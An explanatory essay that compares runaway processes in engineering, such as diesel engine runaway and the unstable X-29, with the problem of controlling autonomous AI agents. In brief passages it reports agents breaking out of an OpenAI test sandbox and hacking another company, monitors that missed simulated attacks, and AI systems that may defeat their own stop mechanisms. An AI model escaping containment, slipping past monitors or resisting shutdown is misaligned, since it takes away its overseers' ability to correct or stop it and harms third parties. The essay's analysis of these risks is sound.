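# Does designing a system mean we can control it? Runaway processes in engineering and autonomous AI agents

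## Runaway processes, points of no return and what control means

In a runaway process, the output drives more of the same process, which grows until it exhausts itself or something outside stops it. Engineers have met such processes in nuclear reactors, chemical plants, aircraft and trading programs. In some cases, the people in charge had drawings of every part and years of experience, but the system still reached a state from which they could not recover it. AI companies now sell software that carries out long tasks without a person approving each step, and people disagree about how far its makers can control it. The engineering cases bear on that disagreement because they show that people can lose control of systems they designed.

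### A diesel engine that will not turn off

A diesel engine compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite the fuel sprayed into it. The amount of fuel sets the power, and because there is no spark to switch off, the ordinary way to stop the engine is to cut the fuel. But if oil leaks into the air passages, or the surrounding air carries flammable vapour, the engine burns that too and can keep running after the fuel is cut. As it speeds up, it pulls in more air, along with more oil or vapour, which makes it run faster still. The Government of Ontario's *Alert* on the hazard warns that a rich vapour cloud can cause an explosion within seconds, before anyone has a chance to act.

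On 14 July 2016 the towing vessel *The Admiral* was moored beside barges near Ingleside, Texas. During long delays the crew ran the engines for about two hours a day, according to SAFETY4SEA's *One dead after explosion in towing vessel*. That day the second engineer heard ticking from the starboard engine as it idled. The first engineer pressed the emergency stop button on the governor, the device that holds an engine's speed steady by adjusting its fuel, but the engine accelerated and white smoke poured from the stack. Moving the fuel rack, the linkage that sets how much fuel the injectors deliver, to its off position did not stop the engine either. The engine's full speed was 800 revolutions per minute, and a mechanical overspeed trip should have stopped it at 900 to 915. Investigators later found the trip in its tripped position, as The Maritime Executive's *Misfiring Cylinder Caused Fatal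 Engine Explosion* (2017) reported, but the engine had kept accelerating until it exploded. Two men in the engine room were severely burned, and one died.

We know a little less about what the engine was burning than the story suggests. The US National Transportation Safety Board, whose summary appears in Professional Mariner's *NTSB*, gave the probable cause of the explosion as a misfiring cylinder that ignited lubricating oil in the sump. A forensic engineer working for the vessel's owner concluded that the engine had run away and had "likely" burned its own lubricating oil. One fuel injector had also stuck fully open, and no record showed that anyone had set the overspeed trip since an overhaul in 2003.

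Two incidents in Australian coal mines are clearer examples. In one, described by Sunol (2005) in *Danger of Methane Explosion from Diesel Engine Systems*, a mine official was driving two contractors underground when methane flooded the tunnel and the vehicle's engine began to race. The driver headed for fresh air, cut hoses in the engine compartment, emptied the compressed-air tank and drained the fuel, but the engine stopped only when the ventilation returned to normal and the methane thinned out. Investigators reproduced the event and confirmed that the engine had been running on methane alone. They also showed that a carbon dioxide extinguisher could stop the engine at full speed. The alert recommended that mines adopt a manual emergency stop that could stop an engine at maximum speed without shutting off the diesel, which rules out any device that works by cutting fuel.

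The advice soon proved useful. Drain (2006) reported in a January alert, *Diesel Engine System Running on Atomised Hydraulic Oil*, that a steering hose on an underground loader had split and sprayed a mist of oil around the engine. When the operator tried to switch off the engine, it revved higher. The operator, whom the mine had trained after the earlier alert, stopped it by discharging an extinguisher into the air intake.

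Engineers had chosen every part of these engines and understood how they worked. In the mine cases, the off switch cut the diesel as designed, but the engines kept running on methane. That is a different fault from a broken switch. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Diesel engine shutdown failure* (2021) describes two mine engines that kept running after operators turned them off, and traces one of the failures to contamination in an air circuit of the safety system. Better maintenance might have prevented that failure, but maintaining the fuel valve would not have stopped the engines that were burning methane.

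### Feedback and growth

The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, an online companion to a standard control engineering textbook, defines feedback roughly as two systems influencing each other in a loop. In *negative feedback*, a rise in some quantity causes a push back down. For example, when an engine speeds up, a governor reduces the fuel and the engine slows. In *positive feedback*, a rise causes a further rise. The engine in the mine investigation is an example. It could burn methane only if its exhaust was already hot, and burning methane heated the exhaust quickly.

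"Positive" here does not mean good. Negative feedback can also be unsafe, because a correction can arrive too late and overshoot, as happens when someone adjusts a shower with a long pipe. FBSwiki lists instability among the drawbacks of feedback, which can make a stable system unstable if engineers use it badly.

When a quantity grows in proportion to its own size, its growth is exponential. If it starts at *x*₀, then after a time *t* it stands at

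*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ e^(*pt*)

where *p* is the *growth rate*. The *doubling time* is 0.69/*p*, since 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Suppose *p* is 0.1 per second. The quantity doubles about every 7 seconds. If the operators need 20 seconds to notice and respond, they face something 7.4 times as large as when it began; if they need 40 seconds, it is about 55 times as large. Doubling the delay squares the factor. Real processes rarely hold a constant growth rate for long (an engine runs short of air, or breaks), but over the short period in which someone might still intervene the formula is often a fair guide.

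### The point of no return

The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which the available controls can still bring the process back. Its edge is the *point of no return*, beyond which nothing the operators can do will bring it back.

The point of no return depends on the available controls as well as the process. On a loader whose only stop is a fuel valve, the engine passes that point as soon as it can run on oil mist. If the operator has an extinguisher within reach, the same engine in the same state is inside the recoverable region. The point also depends on the people, since an extinguisher is of little use to someone who does not know where to aim it. It depends, too, on *control authority*, the largest corrective push that the controls can deliver. The section on the limits of control covers the mathematics of control authority.

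*Margin* is the distance operators keep between normal operation and the point of no return. In a reactor, it may be the gap between the heat the cooling system can remove and the heat the fuel produces. The draft *Glossary of terms* from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, uses that gap to describe a safe state. After a disturbance, the margins must be steady, growing, or large enough to cover whatever is still to come.

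A safety margin can be wide by one measure and still leave almost no time to act. The methane detector in the Australian mine alarmed at 1 per cent, while the engine needed more than 5 per cent to run on methane. Yet Sunol found that the portable detector had been too slow for the engine to be shut down before it was running on the gas.

Operators also may not notice when a process passes the point of no return. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the term "cliff edge effect" for an abrupt change from one state of a plant to another after a small deviation in some parameter. Operators usually notice such a change once it has happened. But a process can also become unrecoverable while every reading is still near normal, if it is already growing faster than anyone will be able to respond.

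### Steering a process and ending it

The IAEA's safety glossary defines control as the function, power or means of "directing, regulating or restraining". It adds that the English word typically implies both monitoring a process and making sure it is corrected when the monitoring shows a need. By this definition, someone who can watch a process but has no means of correcting it does not control it.

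Stopping a process, however, takes much less understanding than steering it. Steering means keeping the process running while adjusting its course, which requires repeated measurement, a reasonable idea of how the process will respond, and corrections small enough not to upset it. To stop the engine, the operator of the loader did not need to know how fast it was turning or how much oil it had taken in. A *kill mechanism* is a device or procedure that ends a process instead of steering it. The best-known example is the *scram*, the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor by rapid insertion of control rods.

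ONR similarly distinguishes equipment that does an operating job and happens to help safety from equipment that is there only for safety. On *The Admiral*, the governor was the first kind and the overspeed trip the second. The stop button, the fuel rack and the trip all worked by cutting injected fuel, so a single event, the arrival of another fuel, defeated all three. Nuclear engineers call this a common cause failure, and their remedy is diversity, meaning backups that work in different ways. An air shut-off would have provided that diversity, unlike another fuel valve.

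Using a kill mechanism can also do harm. At Chernobyl in 1986, the emergency shutdown (scram) briefly increased the reactor's power.

*Fail-safe* means built so that a loss of power or signal puts the system in its safe state. For US passenger trains, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Train electronic hardware and software safety* covers faults that could stop the crew from shutting down the main power and fuel intake electronically. In such cases, the equipment must either shut both down by itself or leave the crew a non-electronic way to do it. Fail-safe design presumes that designers know which state is safe. A train can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft at altitude cannot. The rule for ships, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Failsafe*, therefore requires a separate evaluation for each system or vessel to find the state with "the least critical consequence". Even a sensible choice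 can turn out wrong in a situation the designers did not foresee. For example, shutting off the fuel does not make an engine safe if it is running on vapour.

Engineers can also remove or reduce the hazard itself instead of adding devices that guard against it, an approach called *inherent safety*. For example, Ontario's first recommendation on diesel runaway is not to let diesel vehicles idle where flammable vapour may form, and its last is the automatic air shut-off.

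### Four things that "we designed it" can mean

People who say "we designed it, so we can control it" may have any of four claims in mind.

When people say they control a system they designed, they may mean that they chose its parts, such as the pistons, valves and materials, and how to arrange them. They may also mean that they can predict what it will do in given conditions, that they can change its behaviour by turning a knob or rebuilding a component, or that they can stop it.

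These four claims are easy to confuse because all of them are true of most everyday machines, but some can be true when others are false. The makers of a solid-fuel rocket booster choose every part and can predict its thrust closely, but nobody can turn it off once it is lit. An astronomer can predict an eclipse but can't influence it. Firefighters put out fires in buildings they didn't help design, without knowing which way the flames would have spread. Designing a system is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being able to stop it.

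The makers of the engine on *The Admiral* had chosen its parts, and its ordinary running was predictable. The crew could change its speed until something other than injected diesel began to fuel it. After that, they could neither change its speed nor stop it. The "we" in the slogan is also misleading, because General Motors designed the engine, while the crew ran it with little of the designers' knowledge that might have helped them control it. Neither of the two engineers whom investigators interviewed had any formal training. The chief engineer, who was on holiday that day, said he knew little about the governor or the overspeed trip.

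### Autonomous AI agents

An *autonomous AI agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps with tools, without a person approving each step. In the usual arrangement, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a user states a goal in ordinary language, and a general-purpose model plans, reasons and acts in repeated rounds, using tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface. These agents write software, do research and make purchases. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) highlight that agents, unlike earlier generative AI, can act and directly affect the systems they connect to. Casper and Mindermann include "interruptibility" among ten principles for managing the risk.

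An agent's behaviour comes from training, not from written rules. Its model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that together determine the output for each input. At first these numbers produce nothing useful. A training program has the model predict text or attempt tasks, and after each round it adjusts the numbers slightly to make better answers more likely. After an enormous number of adjustments, the model can do the work. Developers choose the architecture, the training data and the scoring, but no one writes code specifying what the agent will do when, say, a website refuses its login. Developers also give the finished model written instructions, but how it responds to them comes from training too.

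So even in the sense of choosing the parts, "we designed it" applies more loosely to an agent than to the engine. The other three senses are matters of degree. Developers can test an agent to learn how it tends to behave, retrain it, and shut down the program that runs it or cancel its passwords. As with the diesel engine, that last step ends the activity only if nothing else is keeping it going.

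An agent is a runaway process when its output produces more of the same activity, for instance when it starts further agents that start others in turn, or obtains computing power and uses it to obtain more. An agent that deletes the wrong files and then halts has done damage, but it is not a runaway process because its activity did not grow.

According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, the main difference from ordinary machinery is that the AI systems it considers may model their own stop mechanisms and act to defeat them. The loader's engine revved higher when the operator cut the diesel, but it had no representation of the operator or the switch.

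The question is how far designing a system lets us control it, and which of the engineers' safeguards still work when the system is an AI agent. One view is that designers can control what they build and lose control only through avoidable mistakes, such as leaving out an air shut-off. Another is that designers have control only within limits set by the strength and speed of the controls, and that good engineers learn to respect those limits. A third is that some designed systems escape their designers' control altogether, and that a system able to anticipate its own shutdown is a likely candidate. Much of the disagreement is about whether a process slows itself or speeds itself up, whether anyone can see the point of no return and keep away from it, whether the process can be stopped in time, and what changes once the system can anticipate being stopped.

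## The view that designers can control what they build

The most optimistic view of runaway processes is that each one is a mistake somebody could have avoided. The mine vehicles kept running on methane because nobody had fitted a stop that worked without the fuel valve, and such stops exist. People who hold this view accept that operators sometimes lose control of machines, but they think we can learn little about machines in general from badly designed ones.

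### The argument and its best evidence

In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Designers choose the parts of a system and how they fit together.
2. Because they know the parts, they can work out how the whole will behave, by calculation or by testing.
3. Because they know how it can misbehave, they can add brakes.
4. When they overlook something, the system fails, they find out why, and the next version has better brakes.
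5. So designers can control what they build, and any loss of control is an avoidable mistake.

The view that designers can control what they build depends mainly on learning from failure. Designers don't foresee everything, so a single counterexample would refute an argument that relied on foresight alone. But if engineers learn from failures, they can start with quite poor foresight and still gain control, provided they fix old mistakes faster than they make new ones.

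Airliners are probably the best evidence that designers can control what they build. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, who study airline safety, estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. By that measure, flying became about 39 times safer. In 2024 the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, or about one in 5.8 million. Airliners are also hard to make safe, because they fly through weather that nobody controls and can't stop in midair when something goes wrong.

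The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in service, shows how engineers learned from failure. One Comet broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954. The airline grounded the others, engineers modified them to address the causes they thought likely, and flights resumed in March. In April a second Comet broke up. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights, until the cabin split from a fatigue crack. De Havilland had tested a cabin section for fatigue, but that section had earlier been put under much higher pressure, which made the metal more resistant to cracking. It therefore lasted far longer in the test than the real aircraft could in service. Manufacturers changed how they tested cabins, and de Havilland's competitors also benefited.

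The designers of the Comet chose every part, tested the result and were still wrong about how it would behave. A defender of the argument would say this doesn't undermine it, because the failure exposed the error and engineers corrected it.

### Lovelace, Wiener and Samuel

The idea that designers stay in charge of computers is older than computers themselves. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published an English translation of Luigi Menabrea's article on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In Note G of her *Notes by the Translator*, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she wrote that the machine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

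Lovelace was warning readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. The passage is not about safety, but later readers took it as reassurance that if a machine originates nothing, it will never do anything its makers did not put into it.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, rejected this view entirely. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and can be both effective and dangerous as a result. He was disputing the slogan that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. He wrote that people take this to mean a man-made machine will always remain open to human interference and to a change of policy.

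Wiener conceded that perhaps, in principle, we cannot make a machine whose behaviour we could never come to understand. But understanding takes time, and a machine may finish what it is doing before we understand it. Even a machine no more intelligent than we are can act faster than we can judge its actions, so our criticism may arrive long after it could have helped. Wiener compared this to driving a car into a wall before our senses can warn us to stop, which can happen even when the brakes work.

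Learning makes a system harder to control. Wiener's example was a checkers (draughts) program. A simple one gives fixed weights to factors such as the value and mobility of pieces, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also periodically reviews its past games, works out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could beat their programmers. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker, who no longer has a working grasp of how they reach many of their decisions.

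Wiener argued that having the means to change a machine's course is not enough, because human action depends on feedback. We also need the information that tells us to act. He compared paralysis with locomotor ataxia. Someone with paralysis cannot move their muscles, while someone with ataxia may have sound muscles but falls over because they cannot sense where their limbs are. When a machine processes data faster than we can, we are like the patient with ataxia, and "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

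One of Wiener's illustrations is the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom fetch water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Another is a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, whose owner may go bankrupt from unsold stock before learning that he should have halted production six months earlier. The factory is the more telling example because nothing in it needs to be fast. The owner could have stopped the machines on any day of those six months had he known he should. Wiener advised that when we cannot step in after a machine starts, we should be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want.

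Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known learning program for checkers, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion.

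Samuel was well placed to say this, because he had chosen the factors his program considered and written the procedure that adjusted their weights, and he could print out the weights and inspect them. But even if he was right on every point about will and intention, the owner of the bottle factory still goes bankrupt, though he intended to make bottles and the factory has no will of its own. Wiener's worry about time doesn't depend on machines having wills, because he feared a machine that carries out its instructions exactly and at speed.

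Samuel did not change his mind. In drafts of a commentary on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) described an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". By then, two decades of useful computers supported his view. He also recalled that Wiener had been much calmer in 1952, when he believed that computers would always be far simpler than brains and that their only dangers came from our own stupidity. Samuel noted that the gap in complexity had since narrowed, yet he thought Wiener's old conclusion still held. This position is slightly odd, because he kept the conclusion while granting that one of the reasons for it was getting weaker.

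### Safety as ordinary engineering

Modern defenders of this view mostly discuss how engineers work rather than the machine's will. *Machines Smarter Than Men?* included an interview with Wiener and the views of a Dr. Fano, who said that a computer, like a knife, may be dangerous in irresponsible hands, but that nobody would ban knives.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has made the fullest case of this kind. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he discussed an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into them. He argued that nobody would build such a thing, because engineers never pursue one goal regardless of all other consequences. "Even my Cuisinart has a safety guard," he wrote. He accused people who fear AI of imagining an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then announcing that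 we need safeguards.

Pinker's position has changed little. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had challenged him to a debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (September 2026), Pinker called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", under a heading that granted that AI's dangers are real. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026), he distinguished AI safety, as a practical concern, from AI doom.

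Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, applies the same reasoning to real incidents. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about the agents that broke out of an OpenAI test in July and hacked another company. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have held them, were leaky and "horribly designed". This is close to Samuel's view that whatever comes out of a machine was put there by a person. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that in Seoul two weeks later, LeCun said developing AI is safer than building jets, given suitable safety standards. He added that AI improves gradually, in many fields, so a superhuman system won't suddenly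 appear and take over.

President Trump put the conclusion more bluntly in September 2026, when he said of dangerous AI that we will "always have something to stop them". Scribner's *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports the remark and notes that no single off switch exists, because powerful systems run on many computers at once. Days later, the Associated Press' *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI* (2026) quoted him as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart" president. Unlike Pinker and LeCun, Trump did not say how engineers would make the stop work, though his remark depends on somebody having done so.

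### From knowing the parts to knowing the behaviour

The guard on Pinker's food processor works well because its designers knew exactly what they had to prevent, a hand reaching a moving blade. *The Admiral* had an overspeed trip, and investigators found it tripped, but its designers had guarded against too much injected fuel. A safeguard protects against the misbehaviour its designers had in mind, so its quality depends on how well they can predict what the system will do.

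Designers can often predict quite well what a machine will do if its behaviour follows from its layout. In a learning system, they specify how the system will change, but the result depends on its experience. Samuel's checkers program was a mild case, since its weights applied to a short list of factors that a person had named. Training a modern neural network sets billions of numbers, and nobody has assigned a meaning to most of them. This is one reason some people describe AI systems as grown rather than built. A developer can know every line of the training procedure and still not know how the finished model will respond to an unusual request.

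Alan Turing said, in a passage quoted by *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), that it would be "quite easy" to arrange a learning machine's experiences so that it grew into "a previously intended form". He thought this would be cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine, because the point of learning was that the teacher did not fix the result in advance. AI developers today want that kind of control, but they have not found it easy to achieve. LeCun told the Seoul audience that developers can fine-tune language models, meaning give them further training, so that they don't produce dangerous answers. Fine-tuning does make bad behaviour rarer, but it doesn't give anyone a proof that the behaviour is gone.

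A reasonable reply is that testing can replace deduction, for AI as for anything else. Engineers don't deduce everything about a system from its parts. They test wings in wind tunnels, and drug companies run trials of medicines whose workings they only partly understand.

Showing by testing alone that a failure is rare takes a very large number of runs. If a failure has probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 0.05 after about 3/*p* runs, so we need about that many runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than *p*. For the airliners' rate of one fatal accident in 5.8 million flights, this means about 17 million flights without a fatal accident. The world's airlines fly that many in roughly five months, but no manufacturer could do it before selling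 an aircraft. Manufacturers instead rely on physics to reason from a few tests to the conditions in between. If a wing holds at two speeds, for example, engineers have good grounds for predicting what it will do at a speed in the middle.

Developers of AI agents have much weaker grounds for filling such gaps. A small change in wording can alter what a model does. Developers can run many tests cheaply, an advantage over aircraft makers, but the results apply only to situations like those tested and may not carry over to the next model.

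### When failure can teach

The remaining defense of the argument is that engineers learn from failure, as they did with the Comet. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, describes the general pattern. Early cars had no seat belts, and many early X-ray technicians lost their hands to radiation because the machines had no shielding. Engineers found the causes of such disasters and fixed them. This reliably made technology safer, but only after people had died. The early X-ray machines are also evidence against Pinker's claim about how engineers behave. People do sometimes release a technology without a necessary safeguard, usually because they don't yet know that it needs one.

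The aviation industry learns well from crashes partly because nobody can overlook them and they leave wreckage and recordings. The damage, though terrible, is also limited, so the rest of the industry survives to fix the problem. Even so, one crash may not be enough. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed after software, acting on one faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed its nose down. Regulators sent pilots instructions and let the model keep flying. They grounded the fleet only after a second 737 MAX crashed in much the same way the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

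With AI agents, the record on noticing failures is mixed. OpenAI noticed the July break-out and rebuilt its response system. According to Scribner, the company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is how the optimists say things should go. But Scribner also reported a test in which Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its AI monitors ten times each. The monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only 8 in all ten. Anthropic had designed the attacks to be hard to spot, so the figures don't measure how often monitors miss ordinary misbehaviour. They do show that an agent can do harm without leaving anything as obvious as wreckage, so developers may miss the failures they need to learn from.

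LeCun's word "preventable" also needs some care, because nearly any accident looks preventable once investigators have explained it. LeCun told Forlini that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If he is right, containing the agents was possible for competent designers but not for the ones who built the sandboxes. An OpenAI safety researcher has cited the same ignorance as a main reason AI may cause "great harm to the world".

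Pinker and Alexander disagree largely about whether the failures will be small enough to survive. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. If such a catastrophe is possible, learning from failure works only when smaller failures come first and give enough warning. When LeCun claims that progress is gradual, he is in effect claiming that this will happen. This is the most important claim the optimists make, and the airliner record can't support it, because no air crash could have ended aviation.

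Wiener had considered a case where the order might be wrong. He expected that learning machines might one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, since humanity would probably be gone before it had enough experience. Its makers would have to use war games, and if the scoring left out something the country's people cared about, the machine might win by that scoring even if the country did not survive.

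## The view that design gives control only within limits

Many control engineers, who design the devices that hold other machines steady, take a more modest view than Pinker or LeCun. They think designers can control a system only within limits, which depend on how fast the system goes wrong and on how hard and how quickly the controls can push back. They can often estimate those limits before anyone builds the machine.

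Gunter Stein, an engineer at Honeywell who worked on flight controls, made this case in a lecture in Florida in December 1989, *Respect the Unstable*. In the printed version, Stein (2003) listed three facts about unstable systems, meaning systems that run away from their operating point unless something keeps correcting them:

1. They are harder to control than stable systems, by an amount that engineers can calculate.
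2. Their controllers must never fail.
3. Even with a working controller, they are stable only near their operating point.

He illustrated them with aircraft and with the Chernobyl reactor.

The control theorist Karl Åström, who introduced the printed lecture, remembered young researchers who believed that controllability and observability were "the only things that mattered". A system is controllable if its controls can in principle steer it anywhere, and observable if measurements can in principle reveal its state. Neither property depends on how strong the controls are, so a machine can have both on paper and still be impossible to control with the motors it has. Even specialists, then, were too quick to assume that knowing a system's equations meant they could control it.

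### Why a controller can push as hard as it can and still lose

A short calculation shows why stability is only local. Let *x* be how far a system has drifted from where it should be, *p* its growth rate and *u* the corrective push. Then

*x*′ = *px* − *u*

where *x*′ is the rate at which *x* changes. Call the control authority *U*, so that *u* can never exceed *U*.

If the operators push as hard as they can, the drift shrinks only if *px* is smaller than *U*, so *x* must be below *U*/*p*. Above that level, *x* keeps growing despite the full push, which matters less as *x* grows. *U*/*p* is therefore the point of no return, and the recoverable region lies below it. *Saturated feedback stabilizability to trajectories for the Schlögl parabolic equation* (2021) includes a theorem of this kind for a system with one variable. A control with no upper limit can stabilise the system from every starting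 state, however unstable the system is, but a control with any finite limit can't do this if the system is unstable.

This assumes that the push arrives at once. If it takes effect only after a delay τ, the drift first grows by a factor of e^(*p*τ). To be below *U*/*p* when the push arrives, it must have started below

(*U*/*p*) e^(−*p*τ)

With *p* = 2 per second, a half-second delay leaves about 37 per cent of the recoverable region, a one-second delay about 14 per cent, and a two-second delay less than 2 per cent.

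Stronger controls are a poor substitute for faster ones. Doubling *U* only doubles the region, so designers would need controls 7.4 times as strong to make up for that one-second delay, and 55 times as strong for a two-second delay. A higher growth rate shrinks the region in two ways, because it lowers *U*/*p* and increases the proportion of the region lost to any given delay.

### Digging a ditch

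Even inside the recoverable region, a controller that suppresses some disturbances can amplify others. Engineers measure this by *sensitivity*, the effect of a disturbance with feedback divided by its effect without. Sensitivity depends on the disturbance's frequency, which is how quickly it repeats. At a given frequency, a sensitivity of 0.1 means that the controller removes nine-tenths of the disturbance's effect, and a sensitivity of 2 means that it doubles the effect.

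In 1945 the American engineer Hendrik Bode described a constraint on sensitivity, which later engineers extended to unstable systems. For a system with one unstable motion, growing at rate *p*, it is

∫ ln |*S*(ω)| dω = π*p*

where *S* is the sensitivity and the integral runs over all frequencies ω from zero upwards. For a stable system, the right-hand side is zero. The logarithm is negative where the controller helps and positive where it makes things worse, so any improvement at some frequencies requires a worsening at others. An unstable system adds a further π*p* of worsening, which no controller can remove.

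Stein compared this to a conservation law in physics and proposed calling the conserved quantity "dirt". A control designer digs a ditch at the frequencies where disturbances matter most, and the dirt piles up at other frequencies. Automated design software can dig a more elaborate ditch, but the amount of dirt stays the same.

This happens even in systems that are stable to begin with. In *What's New is What's Old*, Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy compared controllers for a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns a satellite. When they raised the controller's bandwidth, roughly its speed of response, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the usual value, it suppressed slow disturbances better, but its worst amplification rose from 1.34 to 3.29. They concluded that a satellite may point most accurately when its controller is much slower than the fastest one the usual safety margins allow.

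A designer might hope to spread the dirt in a very thin layer over all the high frequencies. Stein replied that real hardware behaves predictably only up to a certain frequency, which he called the *available bandwidth*, Ωₐ. Above it, motors lag and structures bend in ways that nobody can model well enough to shape the response. Nearly all the dirt therefore has to fit below Ωₐ. If the designer spreads it evenly there, the sensitivity is

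e^(π*p*/Ωₐ)

Balancing a stick upright on your palm is a good way to get a feel for this. If all the stick's weight is at the top, its growth rate is *p* = √(*g*/*L*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* is the length. Stein put a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second, or about two cycles per second. With a value of 12, the formula gives:

| Length of stick | Growth rate | Doubling time | Sensitivity if spread evenly |
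|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 3.1 per second | 0.22 seconds | 2.3 |
| 30 centimetres | 5.7 per second | 0.12 seconds | 4.5 |
| 10 centimetres | 9.9 per second | 0.07 seconds | 13 |

With the shortest stick in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016), the balancer's own small errors are amplified 13 times. This is why most people can balance a broom but not a pencil. The paper adds that delay and the part of the stick the balancer watches also affect how hard it is to balance.

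How hard a machine is to control can depend as much on its layout as on how fast a disturbance grows. *Fundamental Limitations* (2019), a lecture from Automatic Control LTH at Lund University, gives the example of a bicycle that falls over at a rate of about 2.6 per second, so whatever balances it must respond at least that fast. Moving the steering to the back wheel leaves that rate unchanged but makes the bicycle respond in the wrong direction at first. At about 0.8 metres per second, a walking pace, steering cannot stop the fall, even if the rider designed every part of the bicycle.

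### The X-29

The X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings, was deliberately designed to be unstable. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so when the nose rose, lift increased and pushed the nose up further, which is positive feedback. A stable aircraft avoids this with a tail that pushes down, but the tail adds weight and drag. The designers wanted only slight instability, at supersonic speeds. But the point where lift acts moves forward as an aircraft slows down, so the X-29 was far more unstable below the speed of sound. Its growth rate reached 6 per second, about that of a one-foot stick balanced on end. According to NASA's *The X-29* (2003), the aircraft did not show the overall reduction in drag that earlier studies had suggested.

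Stein estimated the available bandwidth from the limits of the hardware. The sensors worked up to about 120 radians per second, and the hydraulic actuators, which move the control surfaces, up to about 70. But he thought the fuselage began to bend at about 40 and the computers could handle signals only up to 30 or 40, so he used 40 as the available bandwidth.

Spread evenly, the dirt gives a sensitivity of e^(6π/40), or about 1.6. This controller would keep the aircraft from running away, but it would amplify every disturbance below 40 radians per second by 60 per cent. A usable aircraft also has to follow the pilot's slower commands and resist slow disturbances. Stein therefore assumed a ditch at low frequencies, with the sensitivity rising to a flat level at 3 radians per second. The dirt from this ditch raises that level to e^((6π + 3)/40), or about 1.73, which Stein rounded to 1.75.

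Military specifications required a *phase margin* of 45 degrees. Phase margin is the extra lag, measured as a fraction of a cycle, that a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Stein's idealised controller reached only 35 degrees. Several design teams looked for a controller that met the specification, but none found one. The X-29 flew because it received relief from the requirement.

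The teams had used automated design tools from the start, which kept them from seeing the problem. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) quotes the lecture, in which Stein recalled that "we argued for years" about what one team or another was doing wrong. He thought a short calculation at the beginning would have settled it.

Grauer, an engineer at NASA, checked that calculation against detailed models of the aircraft. The conservation law held very well. For one flight condition, the integral came to 9.5872, which is π times the growth rate, in all three versions of the control loop that Grauer compared. The models also confirmed the phase margin of about 35 degrees in the most unstable conditions, so in one of them an extra delay of about 0.04 seconds would have made the aircraft unstable.

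Stein's figure of 40 radians per second was also right, but for the wrong reason. The structure did not begin to flex until about 70. The actuators were the main limit on bandwidth, and part of the control program had raised it from about 25 to 40. Stein had treated available bandwidth as a fixed property of the hardware, so this increase supports the optimists. Good design raised the limit but did not remove it, and the aircraft still missed the specification.

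Grauer then applied the method to the X-59, a newer NASA aircraft designed for quieter supersonic flight. The X-59 is about half as unstable as the X-29, but its structure flexes at about half the frequency, so it is not much easier to control. Estimates based on the hardware alone were too optimistic. Grauer concluded that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set the limits for an actual design.

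### Controllers that must never fail

When an error doubles every 0.12 seconds, a pilot can't take over from a broken controller. "If the controller fails, you eject or you die," Stein wrote. Yet he estimated that even the best electronic equipment fails about once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours.

Engineers deal with this by installing several channels and letting them vote. With three channels, the system keeps working until two have failed. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail in that hour is about 3 in 100 million. The X-29 had three digital computers, each with a simpler analog backup.

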